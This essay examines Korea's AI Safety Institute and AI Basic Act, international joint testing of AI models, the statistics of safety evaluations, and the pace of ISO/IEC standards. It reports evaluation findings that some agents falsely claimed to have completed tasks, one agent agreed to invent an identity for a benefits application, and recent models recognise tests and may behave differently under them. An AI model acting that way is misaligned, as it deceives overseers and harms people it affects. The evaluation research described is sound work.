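The staff figures aren't all comparable. Korea's covers one office, for instance, while Britain's 200 covers the whole institute. Lee was also arguing for more resources. But the UK's budget is almost 14 times Korea's, and no plausible correction to the counting would close that gap.

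The Korean institute has five servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, and rents two of them from a private cloud company. Lee's office said this wasn't enough to test models with trillions of parameters properly. Some arithmetic supports the claim. If each server had eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, it would hold 640 gigabytes. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so loading a single copy would use more than three of the five servers. Testers running thousands of attack attempts need either many copies or a long time.

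A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the institute needs fewer servers of its own to test it, but it needs the developer's permission. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told 김 (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that companies don't give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate them. He said access to models before release is still a problem to be solved through diplomacy and changes to the rules.

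*'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026) describes three agreements the institute can build on. In April 2026 the ministry signed one with Google DeepMind on safety frameworks and test methods. On 17 June the institute signed one with OpenAI to evaluate models together using the institute's Korean-language data. The ministry's agreement with Anthropic followed a day later and includes red teaming of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Kim was still asking for access five months afterwards, so the agreements evidently hadn't secured it.

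### Forty-two models and few results

Between January 2025 and April 2026, the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. If the team was about the size it is now, that is seven models per evaluator in 16 months. That pace leaves time to ask each model a standard set of questions, and perhaps to work more closely on a few, but little time for thorough elicitation, especially in long simulated attacks.

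Outsiders can't check how thorough the evaluations were, because the record the institute published in May 2026 lists the models' names and the subjects of the tests but not the results. The most prominent evaluation listed is of Kanana, a model from the internet company Kakao. The institute and TTA conducted it together and announced it as Korea's first AI safety evaluation.

A month later the institute released its first detailed report, a joint study with its counterpart in Singapore on whether AI agents leak sensitive data. The two institutes found that agents could mishandle sensitive information even while following legitimate instructions. Agents that completed their tasks well didn't necessarily handle data safely. Some agents claimed to have finished a task without using the tools it required. The report identified the models only by letters. Researchers can still use it to understand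 the problem, but buyers can't use it to choose a product, and regulators would need the names before acting.

Kim said that the institute would publish as much as it could from now on, unless the company concerned refused. France's radio agency, by contrast, did not need Apple's permission to announce that the iPhone 12 had failed its test. The Korean institute depends on developers for access, and a developer may refuse access if it expects a bad result to become public.

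The institute may also have been cautious because it sits under the ministry that leads a project to build Korean foundation models, large models that others can adapt. The institute carries out the project's safety evaluations. People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that publishing results could have exposed the gap between Korean models and those of the large foreign companies.

The institute has no power to approve or stop a release. Kim describes its job as supplying evidence that companies and the government can use to decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. Article 32 suggests the same, since developers send their results to the minister.

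Kim wants specialist companies to take on some evaluations instead of the institute doing them all, because testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. Some companies already test AI services commercially. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) reports on a visit to one, Selectstar, which designs evaluations for particular clients and attacks their services to find weaknesses. The institute has also asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks so that an AI agent that misbehaved during a test couldn't reach anyone else's systems.

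That arrangement would look more like telecom, with private laboratories doing much of the testing and a public body helping them meet an international standard. The institute would need a way to tell which laboratories were competent, and its six evaluators couldn't repeat much of the laboratories' work.

### Testing for other countries

Kim wants other countries to accept Korean results, so that a company doesn't have to repeat similar evaluations in each market. Mutual recognition offers phone makers the same benefit. The institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of the main foreign institutes.

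He also argues that Korea can't rely on foreign scores alone, because a model can give safer or less safe answers in Korean than in English. For the same reason, a regulator in Brazil might accept that the Korean institute is competent and still want to know how the model behaves in Portuguese. Phone regulators have a simpler version of this problem, since they accept each other's laboratories but keep their own radiation limits. AI institutes could share results that depend little on language, such as how well a model breaks into a simulated network, and repeat refusal tests in their own languages.

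Korea's larger ambition is to evaluate models on behalf of others. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their most important AI systems, so a third country or an international body might evaluate them instead. In *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026), Kim said Korea would step forward if the need arose. He called this a hope for now, because Korea would first need strong frontier technology and evaluation skills of its own. He considers Britain the leader in evaluation. In August 2026 he told British officials, who coordinate the network of national institutes, that Korea would take an active part in joint evaluations.

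Neutrality would be useful in that role, but Washington and Beijing would also have to trust the tester's skill and its ability to protect model weights and other secrets. An institute with five servers, two of them rented, would struggle to convince them of either.

Some of the Koreans 김 interviewed think the country should first build up practical experience. Park Ji-hwan, who runs the AI trustworthiness company ThinkforBL, compares safety criteria to the blood-pressure level at which doctors begin treatment. Doctors settled on that level after extensive clinical experience, and Park doubts that anyone can work out the AI equivalent in advance. He wants Korea to try international criteria in real workplaces and report what fails. His company trains specialists for this kind of work, so it would benefit from his proposal. The comparison works better for common faults than for catastrophic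 ones, because learning the right limit for biological weapons from experience could require a series of accidents.

Jeon Jong-hong, the ETRI researcher who edits the international standard on AI testing, says that OpenAI and Anthropic often use the word "standard", but that a document only gains a standard's authority through a public procedure and agreement. Jeon has spent years on such procedures and may overrate them. Still, his point applies to the institute's tests as much as to the companies', because other governments have no particular reason to accept a Korean test they didn't help write.

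### Too weak or too burdensome?

Most of the published criticism dates from late 2025, when the decree was still a draft. Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would hurt competitiveness (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, 2025).

IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the act is too weak. It criticises the ministry for declining to use its power to add to the list of high-impact areas. The final rules seem to have added none, because the ministry's January 2026 guideline lists only the ten areas in the act. IAPP also objects that very few models will ever reach the computation threshold. Kaplan's figures support this for Claude, and the two extra conditions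 in the decree strengthen the objection.

IAPP is less convincing about the relief for companies that deploy somebody else's system. The relief covers three of the five duties for high-impact AI and ends if the company substantially changes the system. Making every bank that deploys a system repeat the developer's risk analysis would add little. But the relief is weak because it lets the bank rely on work that no outsider has to check.

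American industry groups and their allies argue that the act is too demanding. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, had serious concerns about the transparency duties, the impact assessments and the way the draft determined which systems were high-impact, and wanted more precise definitions. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, also criticises broad definitions and what it calls blunt regulatory triggers. Its Korean version, 김 and 오마르's *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025), adds that computation thresholds, labels and high-impact designations create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

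The complaint about burden is partly fair for a small firm that has to work out whether its product is high-impact, but it is much weaker against Article 32. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models don't reach that article's threshold, so it can't be burdening many developers, and developers whose models do reach it have spent enough on training to afford a safety report.

The two sides disagree less about the threshold than they seem to. One complains that it covers too few models and the other that computation is the wrong thing to measure, and Kaplan's figures support both complaints. Lowering the threshold to the European level might address the first complaint but not the second. A threshold based on what a model can do would address both, provided that someone had access to the model and could measure its capabilities reliably.

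### The amendments

*AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that the ministry set up a 50-person study group to review the act in late March, two months after it took effect. The group had separate sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group began turning their conclusions into draft articles in September, and the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of 2026. The drafters are also considering AI agents, AI in robots and other machines, and amendments that legislators have proposed. Where opinions are sharply divided, they may offer alternative versions of an article.

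Lee wants the reform to make AISI legally independent, with control over its own budget and appointments. He argues that as an affiliate of ETRI, it struggles to recruit specialists and can't evaluate models independently enough. Independence would make it easier for the institute to publish an unwelcome result about a model from the ministry's own project. Even then, it would still need a legal right of access or an agreement with the developer to test a foreign developer's unreleased model.

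## Can frontier safety tests be made repeatable enough to certify against?

Korea's AI Safety Institute hopes that other countries will accept its results. A certificate for a frontier model would need the same trust, because anyone who relies on it assumes that a second competent laboratory would have reached the same verdict. For a phone's transmit power, that assumption is safe if several conditions hold:

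- The quantity has a definition that doesn't depend on who measures it.
- The laboratory knows how far off its reading could be.
- Laboratories that test the same phone get the same result, within that error.
- Somebody has justified the limit, for instance by working out how much power would disturb other users.
- The phone behaves in the laboratory as it does in use.

Phones don't always meet these conditions, as the iPhone 12 showed, but tests of frontier models have trouble with all five.

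### The score depends on the effort

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its full ability, because no instruction can make it perform at that level, whereas a laboratory can instruct a phone to transmit at full power.

The number of tokens a model may use makes a large difference to test results. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. According to AISI, no model completed the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Laboratories that set a limit of 10 million could all have reached the same wrong conclusion that no model was able to do it.

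Other tests show the same effect. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes a study in which models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only when given more than 10 million tokens. Success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the token budget rose from one million to ten million. For *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI ran seven models on two simulated attacks. Each tenfold increase in computation brought a roughly similar gain, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

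Weaker models do reach a point where more tokens barely help. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two openly released models on 119 hacking tasks, neither gained much from having more than a million tokens. One model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks, yet doubling its allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved its results.

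A standard that capped every test at 2.5 million tokens would therefore measure these two models near their best but understate what the strongest ones can do. Seah and colleagues suggest first testing a comparable model at several limits, then setting the limit above the point where extra tokens stop helping. AISI hasn't found such a point on its simulated networks, so the standard's writers would have to choose the limit on other grounds, such as how many tokens a criminal group could afford.

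The three institutes also ran each hacking task ten times and then changed one setting at a time. Most changes mattered less than they had expected. Neither changing the prompts nor removing the Python tool, one of the models' main tools, made a statistically reliable difference. Without the Python tool, both models ran Python through another tool, but on the easier tasks this raised token use about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. With a tight token budget, the models might have failed many more tasks without the Python tool.

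Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. Between the lowest and highest settings, Model E's average score on the easier tasks fell by about 39%, while Model F's success rate hardly changed. (The report's summary swaps the two names.) Korea's institute found no significant effect of temperature on a different model in tests of fraud and data leaks. A standard can't give one list of important settings for all models, because the settings that matter differ from model to model.

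Incentives are also a problem, because a laboratory that puts little effort into testing finds fewer dangerous capabilities and gives the developer a cleaner report. A certificate of low capability would need to require a minimum level of effort, with records to prove it.

### Three institutes test one model

Accredited laboratories check one another by testing the same item and comparing the results. The international network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has published three joint exercises that resemble these comparisons.

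The first is the closest match. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the openly released model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on school maths problems and on a reading test. The reading score, called F1, combines two kinds of accuracy and has a maximum of 100:

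| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (F1) | Instructions for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic, with four examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, but Singapore's first result implied nearly three times as many wrong answers as the American one. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to token limits and the software that extracts the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was almost the same as the American one.

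Laboratories can evidently find and remove such differences within weeks, at least on school problems with one right answer. But the British and American scores remained 1.6 points apart, more than their stated error margins combined. With a pass mark of 95%, the same model would have failed in Britain and passed in the United States.

The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the British team. The institutes had chosen to try different prompts, so neither had made a mistake. A standard could prescribe one prompt for everybody, though a prompt that suits one model may lower another's score.

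The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language, and the members then checked the scoring in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. For the hacking tests, the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, which made reconciling the results much less work.

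In the third exercise, Singapore again ran the main tests of fraud and data leaks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of the exercises.

This division of labour is efficient, but it shows less about whether laboratories agree than the small first exercise did. If one institute runs the model and the others read its transcripts, they can't find out whether a different token limit would have changed the scores. None of the three exercises had several institutes independently measure a leading closed model's dangerous capabilities and compare the results.

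### Error bars, broken tasks and lenient judges

3GPP publishes the largest error allowed in a radio laboratory's equipment. Statisticians can now calculate part of the error in AI tests. A model that attempts the same task ten times may succeed in some attempts and fail in others, as happened on about half of the easier hacking tasks in the third exercise. Repeating the tasks reduced the uncertainty over the first five attempts, but further repeats helped little, and they cannot make up for having too few tasks.

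Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, use a statistical model to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. They illustrate the method with results from 22 frontier models on three public benchmarks. In many cases, the method measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

Better statistics don't help if the test is broken. The instructions for one hacking task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of a faulty environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but a laboratory that attributed them all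 to a lack of ability could understate what the model can do.

Scoring adds another source of error. People can't read every transcript, so laboratories often use a second model as a judge. In the tests of fraud and data leaks, AISI found that two such judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. With 156 tasks in each language, 23% is about 36 disputed verdicts. The automated scorer in the second exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, generally did better. But Adan and colleagues note that it disagreed with people more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese.

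The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers. If an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask for clarification, the reviewers counted this as a failure, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. More detailed scoring rules would settle many of these cases.

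Uncertainty is also greatest for the strongest models. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI could put only a very loose upper limit on the time horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Some safety claims concern rare events, for example that a model almost never gives ordinary users workable instructions for a weapon. Suppose it does so with probability *p* on each request. If a laboratory makes *n* independent requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which that chance is 5%:

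(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the 3/*n* bound is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the laboratory needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the laboratory needs roughly 47,000 trials.

The joint exercises were far too small for such claims. Even an agent that passed all 156 tasks in one language could have a true failure rate of 1.9%. A popular service may need a much stricter limit than 1 in 10,000, because at that rate ten million requests would produce a thousand failures. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

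A laboratory running this many trials has to rely on automated judges. If the judge misses a quarter of the failures, the laboratory needs 40,000 trials with no detected failures, instead of 30,000, to show the same maximum failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

The trials also have to be independent. A laboratory could write 300 prompts, run each one 100 times and call this 30,000 trials. Suppose one possible prompt in 1,000 always makes the model fail and the rest never do. The true failure rate is ten times the 1 in 10,000 that the laboratory wants to rule out. But a random selection of 300 prompts would have a 74% chance of including none of the failing ones, and the laboratory would then record 30,000 clean results.

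The bound is no use against an attacker, even if the laboratory does everything right, because it applies only when the test requests are a random sample of those the model will later receive. An attacker tries one approach after another until something works, then reuses it. If one prompt in a billion gets past the safeguards, a test of 30,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it. The laboratory can then truthfully report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed with it nearly every time and can share it with others.

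A safeguard test has to report how many hours the testers spent, what access and methods they had, and what they found. If skilled testers fail to break a safeguard in 200 hours, that is evidence that breaking it takes a lot of effort. It doesn't give the probability that the next attacker will succeed, because that attacker may know a method that the testers hadn't thought of.

### Models that recognise a test

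Recent models are more likely than earlier ones to detect that they are being tested. A certificate may therefore describe a model's behaviour during tests, which can differ from its behaviour with customers.

The difference can make a model look better or worse. In the third exercise, one agent agreed to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number with it, but told people to use "such simulations" responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the request was real. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's first guidance for outside evaluators, advises them to report any remark showing that a model has noticed the test, though a model may notice without saying so.

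Two laboratories may also test different versions of a model under the same name, because companies that host it may compress it or limit how much text it can read at once. Either change can alter the model's abilities. Laboratories can manage this problem more easily, by recording who hosted the model and comparing a few early results with published scores.

### What a standard could fix now

Many of the differences between the institutes came from choices that they could have settled beforehand. NIST has drafted a guide to automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, and took comments on it until March 2026. NAAIMES built on that draft. The rules in this table follow the NAAIMES guidance, which leaves the decisions in the right-hand column to the evaluator:

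| Part of the test | Rule that a standard could adopt | Decision still to make |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Tune prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another; record every setting tried | How much effort is enough |
| Repeats | Run each task several times and report the uncertainty | How precise the result must be |
| Scoring | Use the same criteria for every model; check automated judges against people | How often a judge may be wrong |
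| Records | Keep full transcripts, with the versions of the model and the test code | How much to publish |

Separate sets of tasks stop a laboratory from adjusting its prompts to fit the questions it reports results on, but they make the final result less precise because it is based on fewer tasks. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping 20–30% of the tasks for the final result. That would be about 20 of the 79 easier hacking tasks. If each counts once and the model solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

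The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out much of frontier safety testing: attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps people cause harm, and most problems specific to testing agents, for which it refers evaluators elsewhere. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

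Reporting is probably the easiest part to standardise. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network's members agree that a report should let others repeat the evaluation and that templates help. They haven't agreed on how flexible a template should be, or on how much detail to share when it could help an attacker.

Publishing the questions would also let developers train their models on them. A standard can avoid this by making the procedure public and keeping the questions secret. NIST is taking a similar approach in a new programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

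A rigid procedure could stop a good tester from investigating something odd. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a standard audit process that still lets auditors choose their methods and change the scope as they learn more. That freedom makes results harder to repeat. A laboratory could run a fixed set of tests for comparison and report its open-ended investigation separately.

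### Choosing the pass mark

With a fixed procedure, a laboratory could usefully report that a model solved, for example, 56% of a set of hacking tasks with a certain token budget, along with the margin of error. A certificate also needs a limit to compare that result against, and agreeing on the procedure does not justify any particular limit. NAAIMES's guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

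Radio engineers can calculate how much power disturbs other users, but to justify a limit on hacking scores, somebody would have to show that models start to make serious attacks possible at that score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) raises a similar difficulty with biology tests. A model may score well on questions about pathogens because it could help somebody build a weapon, or merely because it knows a lot of microbiology.

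Even with good evidence on that point, the right limit would depend on what attackers can already do without the model and how much risk people will accept in return for a useful product. Specialists can investigate the first, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

Measurement error matters most when a score is close to the limit. In the third exercise, Model F solved 56.5% of the easier hacking tasks with the standard prompt and 50.8% with another. If a law barred any model that scored above 55%, the choice of prompt would decide whether Model F could be sold, even though the institutes' statistical analysis found no reliable difference between the prompts.

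3GPP relaxes its power limits so that a good phone doesn't fail because of error in the laboratory's instruments. For a dangerous capability, a regulator would probably want to tighten the limit instead. If the limit were 55% and the test could be wrong by six points, the regulator might clear only models that scored below 49%. Some harmless models would fail, and their developers would have reason to pay for a more precise test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that outside assessors focus their repeat tests on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

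## Can standards keep up with the models?

A standards body has to publish an agreed test before anyone can certify a model against it. ISO takes 18, 24 or 36 months to do this, according to Roberts and Ziosi, while leading developers now replace their models every few months.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC have used a single set of procedures since 2026, when they merged rules that had differed in places. Under these procedures, ISO/IEC (2026) divides the work into stages:

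| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The committee's member countries vote on whether to start | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparation | A working group of experts writes a draft | No set time |
| Committee | Member countries comment, on several drafts if necessary | At least 8 weeks per draft; the chair may skip this stage |
| Enquiry | All national standards bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
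| Approval | They vote on a final text | 6 weeks; skipped if the enquiry draft needs no technical changes |
| Publication | The central office corrects errors and publishes | Up to 6 weeks |

If one committee draft is enough, the votes and consultations take 38 weeks. Most of the remaining time goes to writing and dealing with comments. The committee must respond to every comment, and its secretariat has up to 16 weeks after the enquiry vote to prepare the final text.

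Committees also need time to reach consensus, which ISO/IEC defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important group of stakeholders. A single objector can't veto a draft, but the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection.

ISO/IEC automatically cancels a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, though it can grant one extension of up to a year. Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the method, doesn't count towards the limit. A standard for frontier evaluations would need such a trial, much like the joint exercises that the government institutes ran. Developing the standard could therefore take longer than the limit, and the models in the trial might be out of date by the end.

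Simple projects can go faster. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a set of training slides from Norway's standards body, gives the shortest route as about nine months.

### Faster routes

A committee can publish a technical specification when a subject is still developing. The specification skips the enquiry stage and needs only one eight-week vote on the finished draft. SC 42, the joint committee on AI, published its overview of AI testing as a technical specification.

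To meet an urgent market need, a committee can issue a publicly available specification (PAS), either by writing it or by adopting a document that an outside organisation has already published. Only one vote, lasting eight weeks, is compulsory before publication. For an outside document, the chair can call that vote without a separate vote to start the project. A PAS lasts at most six years, after which the committee must convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

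An outside document can also become a full International Standard through an adoption process, which seems to have replaced the older "fast track". Any participating country can propose a document if its publisher agrees, and a consortium can apply for the right to submit its own. The committee votes for four weeks on whether to start, and the national bodies then vote for 12 weeks. Publication takes another six weeks, so the whole process takes at least 22 weeks, or about five months.

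The international network of AI institutes could try this route with its guidance on automated evaluations. But the countries that vote on an adopted text can't amend it during the process. If their comments show that it needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, and the document either enters the ordinary procedure or is dropped.

All these routes shorten the voting more than the writing. They save the most time when somebody else has already written a good document.

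NIST is trying to supply such documents through its "zero drafts" project. It asks the public what a standard should contain, publishes an outline, writes a draft, and revises it after further comments. It then submits the draft to an SDO as a proposal. NIST wants to involve people who don't normally attend standards committees, and to give the committee a text on which many disagreements have already been resolved.

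The pilot began in March 2025, and NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered, according to Dunietz's slides on the project. NIST published the first draft, on documentation for models and datasets, 16 months later and took comments until mid-September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The other document, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. It will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific test methods, so it is unlikely to set a token limit for a hacking test.

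Once NIST submits a zero draft, the SDO begins its own procedure, and the committee can still change the text. The 16 months will have been worthwhile if they save the committee more time than that or lead to a better standard. No zero draft has gone far enough through the process to show whether either happens.

NIST also publishes guidance under its own name, which needs no international vote. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft that sets out a four-stage method for building customised evaluations. An organisation can use the method immediately, but results from customised tests are hard to compare.

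### How 3GPP keeps to a schedule

3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, publishes much more complicated documents than SC 42 does, and does so at regular intervals in numbered releases. According to 3GPP's *Releases*, Release 15 ended in June 2019, and the next four ended in July 2020, June 2022, June 2024 and December 2025. Once 3GPP freezes a release, it adds no new functions, but it expects to make many corrections for at least two more years.

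3GPP's dates are predictable, but it is not especially fast. A release takes about as long as an ISO/IEC standard. According to the FirstNet Authority, which runs the US public-safety network, 3GPP plans to approve the contents of Release 21, the first with 6G specifications, in March 2027. *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) dates the final version of the code to March 2029.

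One reason is that 3GPP cuts the content to fit the date. *How 3GPP is put together*, an online guide, explains that if a late feature isn't vital, the responsible group drops it or moves it to a later release. If the feature needs only a few more months, the group can ask for an exception, generally of no more than two quarterly meetings. Companies also have to trim their plans at the start, because the first ideas are often too big for one release.

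Frequent meetings help too. 3GPP holds plenary meetings every March, June, September and December, and its working groups meet in between. More than 590 delegates came to the June 2026 meeting in Singapore, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Its releases also overlap, so a company whose feature misses one release already knows roughly when the next is due.

The dates are slightly less firm than they look. Chen (2023), who chaired 3GPP's radio group, wrote that most of its working groups planned to stop adding functions to Release 18 in December 2023, but the whole release froze three months later. The approval planned for March 2027 is partly a placeholder, because three radio groups will settle their 6G content three months afterwards. Vodafone complained in June 2026 that the plenary kept deferring decisions that affect hardware. Even so, a delay of a few months in a two-year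 programme would be a good result for most standards committees.

SC 42 could copy much of this. Under the 2026 rules, a committee can revise a standard whenever it chooses, and can start the next revision while the current revision is at the enquiry stage. It can also set up a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes, or keep the standard as a database. So a standard could have a stable procedure for testing models and a list of tasks that experts update every few months.

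Companies send so many engineers to 3GPP because they can't sell 6G equipment that works on everyone's networks until they agree on how it should work, so the industry waits for the specification. That incentive would be harder to copy in AI, where developers don't need an agreed test before they release a model. A committee that writes tests for frontier models has to follow a technology whose pace it doesn't control.

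### One exam in 22 months

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge, give an idea of how quickly models improve. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model answered 8% of the questions correctly. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

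The conditions were different, because the models in January 2025 had to answer without tools. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools that included web search and code execution, according to the web page *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Anthropic's description of the test. If tools also added about eight points to Fable 5.2's score, it would have scored about 66% without them, still more than eight times the best score of January 2025.

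The rise took 22 months, less time than a standard takes on the 24-month schedule. SC 42 began work on its red-teaming standard two months after the exam appeared and plans to publish it 13 months after Fable 5.2's result.

The exam tests academic knowledge, so a higher score doesn't show that a model has become more dangerous by the same amount. But standards for dangerous capabilities would face the same timing problem, because the UK institute's narrow hacking tasks are already becoming too easy for the newest models.

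Some parts of a test go out of date much faster than others. Suppose a committee had started work in January 2025 on a standard that used this exam and treated a score of 50% as a warning sign. Leading models would have passed that mark before the committee finished. But a rule that laboratories must report scores both with and without tools would still have been just as useful.

### Four obstacles, according to the standards experts

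Roberts and Ziosi reach a similar conclusion by a different method. For their study of fairness in language models, they chose 50 experts who write standards, adopt them or work for competing organisations. They wanted this mix because people who write standards have an interest in seeing more of them. The interviewees thought the formal bodies' reputation and procedures would help, but described four obstacles.

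- **Adoption.** One reason for the low uptake of international AI standards is that industry consortia and government institutes publish similar documents, and the number of options is overwhelming.
- **Values.** Countries disagree about what is fair. Under the American "four-fifths" rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that it would be illegal to use a standard based on this rule in the UK.
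- **Participation.** SC 42 has 45 participating countries, but richer countries send larger delegations, and civil society groups and small firms struggle to pay for the work. One interviewee thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process.
- **Speed.** Even the faster routes are slow by the standards of AI. Attempts to include more people have slowed the work further, because new members reopen questions that the group had almost settled.

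Roberts and Ziosi consider whether newer organisations could replace ISO and IEC, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did for internet standards. But those internet standards were for interoperability, which companies had their own reasons to support. Another response they consider is for formal bodies to use their faster procedures more often, but this might weaken consensus and would still leave them slower than consortia and government institutes.

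They prefer to divide the work. Formal bodies would handle well-established, or "trailing-edge", matters, mostly through standards for processes and management. More agile partners would write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" problems. For example, an ISO/IEC standard might require a developer to evaluate its model, and a benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, could supply part of the test.

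MLCommons already has a formal liaison with SC 42, but Roberts and Ziosi found the links with AI safety institutes weak. This may be partly because ISO/IEC expects liaison organisations to be multinational and to reach decisions by consensus. A national institute doesn't fit that description, so its staff would normally have to join through their country's standards body.

ISO funded the study through a research grant. Under the study's recommendation, ISO would keep a role but leave the newest and most prominent work to others, so the recommendation doesn't obviously favor ISO.

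### From fairness to dangerous capabilities

Roberts and Ziosi say their case isn't meant to represent every area of advanced AI. Their finding about speed carries over best to other areas, because ISO/IEC's voting periods are the same for a standard on fairness and a standard on hacking tests. The problem may be even worse for dangerous capabilities. They chose fairness partly because it is a relatively mature subject, with years of research on biased algorithms. Evaluators have much less experience with tests of how well a model carries out a long cyberattack, so a committee would have less settled knowledge to write down.

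Differing values are less of an obstacle for frontier safety evaluations. Governments that disagree about fair hiring can still agree that a model shouldn't help someone make a biological weapon. Whether a model has broken into a simulated network is a matter of fact, and standards bodies are used to measurement. Governments will still disagree about where to set limits, so a formal body is better placed to standardise the test method than the limit.

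Participation would be a different problem. A fairness standard needs input from the people a biased system might harm, while a test for biological weapons needs a few specialists, some of whom can't discuss their work in front of 45 national delegations. Wider participation could make a standard for such a test more legitimate but also more useful to an attacker. The proposed division of labour suits this case because a government institute could keep the dangerous tasks secret while an SDO published the rules for running and reporting the test.

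### When the certificate expires

Publishing a standard on time doesn't stop certificates from going out of date. The EU's standards for high-risk AI were late, so companies had nothing to certify against, and faster testing would not have helped. The FIPS 140 scheme for encryption had a standard, but vendors replaced their products while the certificates were still in the queue, a delay that faster testing could reduce but faster drafting could not.

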